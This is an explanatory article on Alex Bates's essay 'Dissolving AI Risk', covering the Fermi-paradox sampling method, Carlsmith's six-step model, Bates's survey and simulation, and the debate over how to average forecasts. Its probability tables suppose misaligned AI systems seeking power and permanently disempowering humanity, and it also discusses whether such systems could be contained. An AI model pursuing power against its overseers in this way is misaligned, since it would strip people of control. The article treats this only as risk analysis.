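# Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk": parameter uncertainty and estimates of AI catastrophe

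## The Fermi paradox paper and the six-step model of AI risk, 2018 to 2021

Alex Bates, a health economist, posted the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 under the name Froolow. He put the probability that an AI nobody directs will permanently disempower humanity at about 1.6%, whereas simply multiplying the answers from his own survey gave 18.7%. He also argued that we probably live in a world where that risk is below 3%, and that people had missed this because they reason badly about chains of uncertain probabilities.

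Froolow took the essay's method from a 2018 paper on why nobody has found aliens, and its model from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke AI catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability.

### The Drake equation and the empty galaxy

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars and has had billions of years in which civilisations could arise and spread, yet nobody has seen a sign of one. This is the Fermi paradox. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, mainly to get discussion going at the first scientific meeting on the search for them:

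N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The last column below shows the ranges that the authors of the 2018 paper later gave to each factor.

| Factor | Meaning | Range in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed in the galaxy per year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Fraction of habitable planets where life arises | Practically 0 to 1 |
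| f_i | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

People who use the Drake equation have usually multiplied together a best guess for each factor and reported the product, while admitting that some of the guesses are shaky. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, objected that this product is an expected number of civilisations, whereas finding no others is surprising only if the probability that none exist is small. The expected number can be high even when that probability is high too. The blogger Scott Alexander, explaining the paper in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), imagined God flipping a coin and making ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The expected number is five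 billion, but there is a 50% chance of zero, so finding none would not be surprising.

The paper's toy example shows the same effect in a chain of nine factors, which multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises around a given star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the probability per star is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars has 100 civilisations on average. The probability that the galaxy is empty is then (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power 10¹¹, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

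Suppose instead that each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The average of each factor is still 0.1, and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But the probability of an empty galaxy is now 21.45%.

Products of uncertain numbers are lopsided, and that accounts for the change. If all nine factors happened to take their highest value, the expected number would be 51,200, and rare draws towards that end hold up the average of 100. A middling draw gives about nine civilisations, and roughly a quarter of draws give fewer than one. In the crowded cases the probability of an empty galaxy was already nil and could not fall any further, while in the sparse ones it is substantial. So the uncertainty leaves the mean where it was and moves the probability of zero by more than forty orders of magnitude. (In the AI case the model's output is itself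 the probability of a single event, and whether the argument survives that change is a separate matter.)

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then turned to the Drake equation. They collected published estimates of each factor, drew one at random for each, and multiplied the draws to get a synthetic estimate, which combines different authors' answers. They repeated this many times. The median synthetic estimate was around a hundred civilisations in the galaxy, yet the method gave a probability of about 30% that we are alone in the galaxy and about 10% that we are alone in the observable universe.

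In a question-and-answer page on the paper, Sandberg explained why it mixes one author's guess about planets with another's about intelligence. Authors may, perhaps unconsciously, choose factors that fit together. One school tends to end up with about one civilisation per galaxy, and another with a number of civilisations roughly equal to the number of years a civilisation lasts. Random mixing breaks up that correlation. Sandberg treated the result as the range of opinion among people who have studied the question, not as an astronomical measurement. He thought that range was too narrow and too optimistic, since sceptics write fewer papers about aliens. If even those estimates leave a good chance that the galaxy is empty, better estimates should leave a higher chance.

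In its own model, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" replaces the published guesses with the ranges in the table. It gives six of the factors a log-uniform distribution, in which each power of ten within the range is equally likely. For the fraction of suitable planets with life, it uses 1 − e⁻ʳ, where r is the number of times one would expect life to start on such a planet in the time and volume available. The middle half of the distribution for r runs from about 10⁻¹⁵ to more than 10¹⁴, so nearly every draw makes life either almost universal on these planets or almost non-existent. Sandberg defended the width by arguing that little is known about the chemistry, and that the rate could be a hundred orders of magnitude lower if life needs a long sequence of parts to fall into the right order by chance.

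With these ranges, the probability that we are alone is 52% in the galaxy and 38% in the observable universe. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million. The software company Lumina rebuilt the model and got 48% for the galaxy, close to the published 52%. When it fixed each factor at its median instead, the model gave 2,000 civilisations and no chance of an empty galaxy.

### Fodor's critique

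James Fodor, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Fods12, raised an objection that applies to any model of this kind. Four of Drake's factors are fractions, which cannot exceed one but can be arbitrarily small, so widening the uncertainty about them nearly always makes an empty universe more probable. Fodor pointed out that this can move an estimate in the wrong direction. If chemists thought of another way life might begin, that should make life more likely, but a modeller who treated it only as extra uncertainty would extend the range downwards and conclude that life was less likely.

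His other main complaint was that the result depends mainly on one factor, the fraction of habitable planets where life arises, which the authors had modelled differently from all the others. When he gave that factor a log-uniform range drawn from the literature, the probability that we are alone in the universe fell to 0.004%. With his own preferred values for every factor, he got 6% for the galaxy and effectively zero for the universe.

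The paper's robustness checks address the first complaint better than the second. With every other factor at its most optimistic value, uncertainty about the origin of life alone gives a 41% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32% probability that we are alone in the universe. The result therefore does not depend on combining many factors, but a reader who rejects the paper's range for this one has little reason to accept the figure for the universe.

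The estimated chance that we are alone in the galaxy is less sensitive to these assumptions. It stayed at about 50% in Fodor's own run with the log-uniform range. Lumina also thought the published range for the origin of life was too extreme, but still found chances of 17% and 23% under two much more moderate assumptions. Fodor also checked some of the lowest published estimates against their sources and found that four of six were misreported. This matters for the resampling exercise, though Sandberg wrote that removing the very pessimistic estimates does not change the overall structure.

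Some of Fodor's readers replied that the long tail of low values is the paper's point, not an artefact. There is a paradox only if we can be confident that none of the factors is tiny, and nobody can be confident of that about the origin of life. I think this is right about aliens, but it shows that the method needs at least one factor that is uncertain across many orders of magnitude. Bates accepted that the uncertainty about AI probably spans fewer orders of magnitude.

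Uncertainty does not always make the bad outcome look less likely. Sandberg suggested applying the same approach to chains of events such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, where he expected it would sometimes show that a risk that looks acceptable has a heavy tail.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

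Carlsmith's argument has six premises. Each after the first has a conditional probability, which is the probability that it is true given that the earlier premises are true. He thought it 65% likely that APS systems would become feasible, and 80% likely that there would be strong incentives to build them if they did. The probability of both is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. The last column gives the running product through all six premises.

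| By 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but which still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
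| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. The two steps at 40% account for most of the reduction, and without them the product would be about 32%.

On the third step, he expected it to be very hard to make a system fully safe when its builders select it for good behaviour without directly controlling its objectives. But a system only needs to behave safely in the situations it actually encounters, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A dangerous system must also look attractive enough for someone to deploy it, and he expected testing to expose many problems before then. On the fifth step, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is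 about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control. He thought the world might still manage an effective response at that point, but he was far from certain.

He warned that multiplying the probabilities could understate the risk. When people judge a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that adding premises lowers the answer whatever the facts. And the catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding, which makes the product a lower bound; he would have added a percentage point or two for that. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this proved little, since he was by then used to thinking about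 the original six.

The estimate was also unstable. When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end guesses for all the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also tried sampling from a range for each step, much as the Fermi paper had done. This narrowed the spread, but he warned that it failed to capture some of the correlations. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the individual steps.

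### Uncertain numbers, uncertain models and two averages

An estimate like Carlsmith's 5% can be wrong because the probabilities given to the six steps are wrong or because the model has the wrong steps. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model, taking its structure as given. In a two-step model, for example, everyone might agree that the first step has a probability of 50%, while half the forecasters give the second 10% and half give it 90%. The risk is then 5% or 45%, depending on who is right.

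Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which steps a model should have and how they should combine. Suppose two independent events each have a probability of 50%. The probability of catastrophe is 25% if it requires both events, but 75% if either one is enough. Better estimates of the two 50% figures would not show which model is correct. Bates's essay deals mainly with parameter uncertainty and largely keeps Carlsmith's structure.

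Combining a spread of forecasts into one number requires some kind of average. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 5% and 45% is 25%, the same result as using the forecasters' average of 50% for the second step.

The other average is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. To average n forecasts this way, one multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. The odds for 5% and 45% are about 0.053 and 0.818. Their product is 0.043, and its square root is 0.21, which corresponds to a probability of about 17%.

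The two averages differ more when forecasters disagree more. If the forecasters were split between 0.1% and 99.9% on the second step, the arithmetic mean of the risk would still be 25%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to about 2%. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds.

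## The 2022 essay: survey, simulation and results

In 2022 Bates won $25,000 in effective altruism's Criticism and Red Teaming Contest for two essays on cost-effectiveness models. One reviewed the model the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to compare charities, and the other described methods for handling uncertainty in such models. Some of the judges wondered whether the essays' lessons would apply in fields where less is measured, and Bates wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* partly as an answer. He described his knowledge of AI risk as lapsed and presented the essay as a point about statistics rather than a discovery about AI.

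### The contest question

He entered the essay in a competition that the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had opened that September. The fund's Nick Beckstead offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about AI. One question was how likely humanity is, if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, to lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential. Beckstead defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap programs able to do any human job would.

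Beckstead's own estimate was 15%. He offered $500,000 to anyone who moved it down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million to anyone who moved it below 3% or above 75%. He defined his probabilities as fair betting odds, at which he would be about equally willing to bet for or against. He found Carlsmith's estimates fairly reasonable, though perhaps a little low overall, and expected to change his mind if someone showed that the individual premises deserved much higher or lower probabilities. Moving his estimate to 1.6% would have qualified for the largest prize.

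### Six questions for 42 people

Bates searched the archives of the Effective Altruism Forum and of LessWrong, a related discussion site, for models that listed the steps to catastrophe and gave each a probability. He found eleven, but ten of them were reviews of Carlsmith's report that put new numbers into the same model. Well-known works by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did not qualify because they gave no probabilities.

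Bates could not reuse Carlsmith's numbers, because they covered only the period up to 2070 and included the chance that nobody builds the AI. So he wrote his own survey, with the six questions below. In the second question, an aligned system is one that pursues the goals its designers intend.

| Probability, given the earlier answers | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If someone invents AGI, there will be strong incentives to build it and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
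| 2. Aligned systems will at first be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| 3. Nobody will deliberately give AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| 4. AGI will encounter "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| 5. It will scale up until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
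| 6. This will be an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates's survey assumes that someone invents AGI, so he dropped Carlsmith's first step. He also dropped the 2070 deadline. He added a question about deliberate misuse because he thought Carlsmith's model did not separate misuse from loss of control, although Carlsmith's steps already concerned power-seeking that nobody intended.

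The misuse question can make a simulated case count as low-risk because misuse is so likely. Someone who is 90% sure that a person or government will turn AGI against humanity has to answer 10%, which caps the estimated risk from out-of-control AI at 10%. Bates acknowledged that AI would still kill most people in such a case, even though it would not be out of control.

The 42 respondents came from the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen called themselves experts, either fully or marginally. Bates had also meant to include the AI Alignment Forum, where many specialists post, but he misread his notes. The respondents were unusually interested in AI risk, and he accepted that his headline figure was an estimate of what their community believes. Any systematic error in those beliefs would make his result wrong to the same degree.

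Froolow made few changes to the answers. About a third of respondents had typed "50%" where he wanted "50", and he caught these errors with a check question at the end. He also changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every answer of 100% to 99%, because a single answer of 0% or 100% would have made the geometric mean of the odds zero or infinite. He assumed that people who gave these answers meant "almost certain". As a result, an answer of 99.9%, which he left unchanged, counts as more confident than an answer of 100%.

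Bates listed several flaws in the survey:

- He did not tell people whether to allow for some other catastrophe ending humanity first. Some allowed for it and some did not, so he thought the answers were on average slightly too high.
- Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways.
- He asked for single numbers, though some people wanted to say that they were torn between a high answer and a low one.
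- The contest question assumed AGI by 2070, but seven respondents expected it later and three expected it in 2070 itself. Their answers did not differ much from the others, so he kept them.

Froolow was somewhat reassured that people's direct estimates of the overall risk (23.2%) were close to the product of the six averages (18.7%). The averages in the table are geometric means of odds rather than ordinary averages, which affects the comparison with 1.6%.

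The experts were more worried than the other respondents. Bates thought this was because people who find AI alarming are more likely to become experts on it. He thought their answers about disempowerment accounted for almost all of the difference. On average, the experts gave a 75.9% chance that humanity would fail to contain a misbehaving AI, compared with 57% for all respondents. But substituting the experts' figure into the full survey raises the product only from 18.7% to about 25%, a little over half of the way to the experts' 29.6%. Most of the remaining gap comes from their answers on misuse, alignment and whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

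### How the simulation works

The sampling method is the one that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used on published guesses about aliens. Bates applied it to his survey as follows:

1. For each of the six questions, pick one respondent's answer at random. The six answers usually come from six different people.
2. Multiply them to get one synthetic estimate of the risk.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Count how many of the estimates fall into each range of risk, and take the geometric mean of their odds.

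To explain why this gives a low figure, he used the question about disempowerment, where the most common answer was around 60%. If all six steps had a probability of 60%, the risk would be about 5%. A small amount of uncertainty about each step would make little difference, since a draw of 70% on one step can almost make up for a draw of 50% on another. For example, 50% × 60% × 70% is 21%, almost the same as 60% × 60% × 60%.

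This stops working when some answers are very low. Suppose the first four draws are 60% and the fifth is 10%. The product is then about 1.3%, and even if the sixth and last draw is 100%, it stays there. No probability can exceed 100%, so multiplying by a later one can't raise the product to make up for an earlier low draw.

Bates thought that every step-by-step model he had found wrongly assumed that high and low guesses cancel out. They do cancel out in the ordinary average, but low guesses pull down the typical estimate, as in the toy example about aliens. If each of two steps is equally likely to get an answer of 20% or 100%, the average answer is 60% and the four possible products are 4%, 20%, 20% and 100%. The average product is 36%, which equals 60% × 60%, but three of the four products are well below it.

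### Results

The geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 synthetic estimates was about 1.6%. It is an approximation, because Bates could not get his computer to take a 5,000th root, but he judged it close enough. The 18.7% came from averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying the averages, whereas the 1.6% came from multiplying first and averaging afterwards. (The ordinary average of the same synthetic estimates was 9.65%.)

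About half of the simulations had a risk below 3%: about 38% fell into the lowest band on Bates's chart, and another 13% or so were above that band. Around 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

Bates cared more about this spread than about the 1.6%, which he asked readers not to over-emphasise. He preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world, meaning one where the risk is below 3%. He pointed out that a pessimist could draw a more worrying conclusion from the same chart. If the average is moderate and half the cases are nearly safe, the other cases must be more dangerous than the average, and anyone who learned that we were not in a low-risk world would have reason to worry much more.

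Each simulated world combines opinions from different people, such as one person's view of alignment with another's view of misuse. To conclude that we probably live in a low-risk world, we must also assume that the share of low-risk combinations matches the probability that the risk is actually low. Bates thought the weakest part of his argument was treating a survey of this community as a reliable distribution of the risk.

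He also looked for the questions that best separate low-risk worlds from dangerous ones, which he defined as those with a risk above 35%. The question about incentives helped little because nearly everyone gave a high answer. The question about alignment was more useful, because almost no dangerous world had an answer of 20% or less. He thought two others were the most informative: whether the probability that someone deliberately gives AI the task of ending humanity is below about 60%, and whether the probability that a misbehaving AI disempowers humanity is below about 50%. He set misuse aside as a different kind of disaster and concluded that containment, meaning our ability to stop a misbehaving AI, was the most informative thing to study. In his conclusions, though, he named the difficulty of alignment instead.

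### Bates's own checks

Bates had planned two alternative versions of the analysis. In the first, he used only the estimates of the 14 self-described experts. In the second, he used the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, multiplied their odds by 1.5 and assumed that someone invents AGI. He chose 1.5 because it raised the overall risk to the Future Fund's figure, and admitted that the adjustment had no methodological justification.

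Both versions had the same lopsided shape as the main result, with many low estimates and a few very high ones. But only around 35% to 40% of the simulations came out below 3%, compared with about half in the main analysis. The geometric mean of odds was also higher in both, and highest for the experts. These results support Bates's view, as he argued, that the distribution matters. But the claim that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world holds only in the full survey, and only narrowly.

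Froolow committed to using the full survey before he saw the results. He chose it because nobody has an objective test for who counts as an expert, and because the full survey's average was closer to the Future Fund's 15%. The first reason is fair, but the second is weaker, because he was trying to find out whether that 15% was right.

He then ran three more checks to see whether something other than uncertainty was producing the result.

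Bates also ran the simulation on the original, unadjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers. Low-risk cases were again much more common than high-risk ones, so the pattern does not come from Bates's survey alone. These estimates include the chance that nobody builds AGI by 2070, so they do not answer the contest question.

To test the model with almost no uncertainty, Froolow made 20 versions of each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, all within 1% of the original. Sampling from these gave almost exactly the same answer as multiplying Carlsmith's numbers. This is good evidence that the spreadsheet works as intended and that the lopsided shape of the results comes from wide disagreement between the survey answers. The test cannot show whether that disagreement is a good guide to the facts.

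To address the objection that adding uncertain steps can make any risk look tiny, Bates merged some steps that might not be separate. He combined disempowerment with existential catastrophe, and deploying an AGI with giving it access to high-impact resources, which reduced the model from six steps to four. The shorter model produced somewhat fewer very low estimates, since six low draws in a row were no longer possible, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed.

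The shorter model is a weaker test of the 1.6% estimate than it looks. Bates merged two steps by multiplying each respondent's answers to them. The geometric mean of a product is the product of the geometric means, so this merging leaves the geometric mean of the probabilities unchanged. The geometric mean of odds is a different measure, but the two are close when risks are small. Removing a step or adding another route to catastrophe would have been a more demanding test.

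Froolow acknowledged gaps in his checks. The method fails if the answers to different questions are strongly correlated, and he had found only one structural model to test. That model also assumes in effect that there is only one AGI. The risk could be quite different if people contain the first but then have to contain a second and a third.

### What he told funders

Bates expected the essay to change little for most individuals. Few people would have claimed to know the risk to better than a factor of ten, and his figure was within a factor of ten or so of the usual estimates. But he thought organisations with money to spend should prepare for two different situations instead of planning for a moderate risk that might not exist.

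In a high-risk world, it might be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, governments might treat AI more like natural pandemics, relying mostly on trust until something goes wrong and then responding with enormous resources. Finding out which world we are in could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions, so Froolow wanted funders to spend much more on that question. This meant funding research on individual steps, especially containment, and focusing less on the overall probability.

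This advice depends on the low-risk and high-risk worlds being real alternatives that research could tell apart. If the spread in the simulation mostly reflects differences between respondents' guesses, better estimates would still help a funder, but they might not show two clearly different situations to plan for.

Bates also wanted funders to commission work on structural uncertainty, which he called the most important gap his essay had revealed. He hoped the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which was building a more detailed map of the routes to catastrophe, would soon fill it. He advised people who explain AI risk to the public to focus on why containment would be hard, since experts and non-experts disagreed most on that point.

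Froolow did not think his result meant AI was safe. He wrote that he would have to think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if a doctor told him it carried a 1.6% chance of killing him. He expected most work on reducing AI risk that was cost-effective before his essay to remain so. His figure covered only AI that nobody controls, so it excluded, for example, a country using AI to wage a genocidal war.

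### From the Future Fund to Open Philanthropy

The Future Fund contest collapsed before its December deadline, when FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that very probably no one would receive a prize.

Open Philanthropy (2022) then announced its own contest, with less prize money and different judges. It accepted work posted since 23 September 2022, so that people who had written entries for the Future Fund could submit them. When the contest opened the following March, Open Philanthropy (2023) offered a total of $225,000 for six winning entries.

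*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* won one of two $25,000 third prizes in a contest with 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries. They liked some entries for arguing clearly for positions they disagreed with, so the prize does not show that they accepted the 1.6% estimate.

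## Which average gives the probability of catastrophe

Much of the early criticism of the essay was about the 1.6% figure. Several readers accepted that many of the simulated cases carry little risk, but denied that this makes the overall probability of catastrophe anywhere near that low. They thought Bates's own survey implied nearly 10%.

### Counts and probabilities

Ted Sanders, who had entered the same contest, raised the objection in a comment on Schukraft's announcement of the winners. He thought the method made perfect sense for alien civilisations, because the expected number of them and the probability that there are none are different quantities. But he saw almost no sense in splitting a probability into probabilities of probabilities and then taking their geometric mean.

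In the Fermi paper's toy example, uncertainty raised the chance of an empty galaxy because cases with many civilizations could not offset cases with few. With AI, the high-risk and low-risk cases do offset each other. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is 18%, the average of the two. The bad case raises the answer by as much as the good case lowers it, and no later step in the calculation depends on the spread.

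The Fermi paper's final figure for the toy galaxy, 21.45%, is the arithmetic mean of the probability that the galaxy is empty, taken over all possible values of the nine factors. The equivalent step for AI is to take the arithmetic mean of the synthetic estimates, which gives 9.65% instead of Bates's headline 1.6%.

### Why spread does not change the arithmetic mean

Take two of the survey questions, with answers a₁ to aₙ for one and b₁ to bₘ for the other. The simulation picks an answer to each at random and multiplies them. Over all possible pairs, the average product is:

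(1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ = (1/n Σᵢ aᵢ) × (1/m Σⱼ bⱼ)

The mean of the product equals the product of the means if the draws are independent, which they are in Bates's simulation because he picks each answer without regard to the others. With two questions, multiplying one answer aᵢ by each of the b answers gives products that average aᵢ times the mean of b. Averaging that over the a answers gives the mean of a times the mean of b. The same reasoning extends to six questions.

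Parameter uncertainty alone therefore cannot lower the arithmetic mean. If each of six steps is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, about two thirds of the cases fall below 3%, but the average risk is 4.7%, the same as if every step were fixed at 60%. Bates was right that most cases can be low-risk, but the few high-risk cases offset them exactly in the average.

The arithmetic mean can be found without a simulation. At a commenter's request, Bates took the arithmetic mean of the answers to each survey question and multiplied the six means, which gave 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the simulation. He attributed the small gap to missing survey answers, but random variation in the 5,000 draws could also explain it.

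This also weakens Bates's claim that people overestimate AI risk because they ignore uncertainty. Multiplying the mean probability of each step doesn't cause that overestimate, though multiplying the most common answer for each step might, if a few very low answers pull the mean below it.

### Where the 18.7% and the 1.6% come from

Bates used the geometric mean of odds for both figures, before multiplying in one case and after it in the other.

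| Average used | Average each question, then multiply | Multiply, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.74% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to confident answers, those close to 0% or 100%. It was high for most of the individual questions because most answers to them were high, but low for the products because most of those were low.

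A model with two steps shows the same pattern. Suppose the probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 99%. The geometric mean of odds for each step, converted back to a probability, is about 77%, and multiplying the two gives 59%. If we multiply first, the four possible products are 1%, 9.9%, 9.9% and 98%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 22%. The arithmetic mean is 29.7% in either order. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the averaging method rather than from uncertainty that earlier forecasters had missed.

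Another commenter checked the 1.6% headline figure against Bates's own chart. In 7.6% of the simulated cases, the risk was above 35%. Even if the risk in every other case were zero, the overall probability would be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%. Around 5% of cases had a risk of 50% or more, which raises the minimum to about 3.4%, above the 3% threshold for the Future Fund's largest prize.

### A bet on two coins

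The Future Fund had asked for probabilities that could serve as fair betting odds. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no role in the contest, tested the geometric mean of odds with a bet on two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think these are equally likely. You win $80 if both coins land heads and lose $20 otherwise.

The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, depending on coin B. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the expected gain is 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5, and the bet is worth taking. Over a thousand such bets, each with a newly chosen coin B, you would expect to win about 250 and finish about $5,000 ahead.

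The odds for 1% and 49% are 0.0101 and 0.961. Their geometric mean is 0.0985, which corresponds to a probability of about 9.0%. Rheingans-Yoo gave 9.85%, which is the odds rather than the probability. Anyone who used 9.0% would expect to lose about $11 per bet, so they would turn down a profitable offer.

Bates argued in a footnote that the geometric mean of odds gives fair betting odds under some scoring rules, but later asked readers to ignore the argument. A scoring rule penalises forecasts by how far they were from what happened. If you think the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 25%, whether the penalty uses squared errors or logarithms.

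The survey therefore supports an answer of about 9.7% to the contest question, as Zach Stein-Perlman also argued in the comments on Schukraft's announcement. That is lower than the Future Fund's 15%, but not low enough to reach the 7% threshold for a prize. Bates replied that the contest rules did not require entrants to share the fund's conception of probability.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

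Jaime Sevilla, who had written guides to combining forecasts, did not think Bates's choice of average was a major fault. Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling the opinions of several forecasters. In the two large comparisons he knew of, it was more accurate than either the arithmetic mean or the median. A 1978 experiment found little difference between the two means, but he suspected that its forecasts fell in a range where the two means are nearly equal.

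Bates made a related argument for using the geometric mean of odds. Someone who says 99.99% is making a much stronger claim than someone who says 99%, but the difference barely changes the arithmetic mean. If three people answer 50%, 99% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 82.7%, and changing the last answer to 99.99% raises it only to 83.0%. The same change raises the geometric mean of odds from 95.5% to 99.0%.

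There is also a theoretical argument, based on a property called external Bayesianity, which means that the pooled forecast should be the same whether the forecasters update on new evidence before or after someone pools their views. *Aggregating forecasts*, a post on LessWrong, credits Allard and colleagues with the theory and Satopää and colleagues with the empirical support.

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 1% and 50%, and then see evidence that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The evidence doubles each forecaster's odds, so the geometric mean of their odds doubles too, and the pooled probability rises from 9.1% to 16.7% whether we pool the forecasts before or after updating. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises from 25.5% to 40.6% if we pool first, but only to 34.3% if the forecasters first update to 2.0% and 66.7%.

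*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean, using the case of two experts who give probabilities of 10% and 1% when you have no idea which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. Defenders of the arithmetic mean also answer the argument about evidence. They say new evidence should change how much we trust each forecaster, because one of them thought that evidence more likely than the other did. In the earlier example, this shifts weight towards the forecaster who said 50%, and the weighted average of the updated forecasts is again 40.6%.

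Academic philosophers also study how to combine opinions, and Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* is a book on the subject. A known difficulty with geometric pooling is that the result can depend on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both put catastrophe at 10%. One gives 80% to AI being easy to align and 10% to people containing a misaligned AI, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling their answers on catastrophe alone gives 10%. Pooling all three outcomes geometrically gives catastrophe a probability of 15%, even though both forecasters put it at 10%. The arithmetic mean is 10% either way.

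Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper, was a prominent critic of Sevilla's default. In one example from that discussion, two surveyors estimate the chance that a holiday flat will collapse on any given night. One says 50% and the other says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in three million, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25%. Nobody should sleep in the flat while there is an even chance that the first surveyor is right, even though the geometric mean makes it look safe.

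Sevilla recommends the arithmetic mean in cases like this, where the numbers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions rather than from forecasters who have each weighed everything they know. If exactly one of the estimates is correct and we don't know which, the rules of probability require us to average the probabilities.

Bates's two main claims depend on different interpretations of the same 5,000 simulated cases. He described the cases as worlds we might be living in, each with its own level of risk. On that interpretation, they are mutually exclusive possibilities, and the overall probability of catastrophe is 9.65%. To get 1.6%, we have to treat the cases as opinions to pool, but then the share of them below 3% is just the share of opinions below 3%, and we can't use it as the chance that we live in a low-risk world.

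Sevilla's evidence doesn't rescue the 1.6% either, because it comes from pooling forecasts that real people made. Sevilla himself thought Bates should have pooled each person's overall probability of catastrophe. The survey had asked for this directly, and the geometric mean of odds of those answers was 23.2%. (Multiplying each person's own six answers and pooling the products gives 2.3%, so the respondents' direct and step-by-step answers were far from consistent.)

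Stein-Perlman and Sanders objected that a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero. Sevilla reasonably replied that anyone who gives 0% is not taking the question seriously, and that moving the most extreme answers in to the 5th and 95th percentiles limits the influence of outliers. High forecasts, by contrast, can dominate the arithmetic mean. If one expert in ten says 90% and the rest say almost zero, the mean is still about 9%. A reader who thinks the alarmed respondents are badly mistaken has a reason to go below 9.7%, but the mathematics of uncertain steps does not provide one.

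### Whether the distribution matters more

Bates conceded most of this. He had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and could not give a principled reason for it. He said that if he had only found a new way of averaging, his argument would have been "mathematical sophistry". His main point was that any single average hides the distribution. He gave the example that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but a shop that ordered trousers to fit the average would not sell any.

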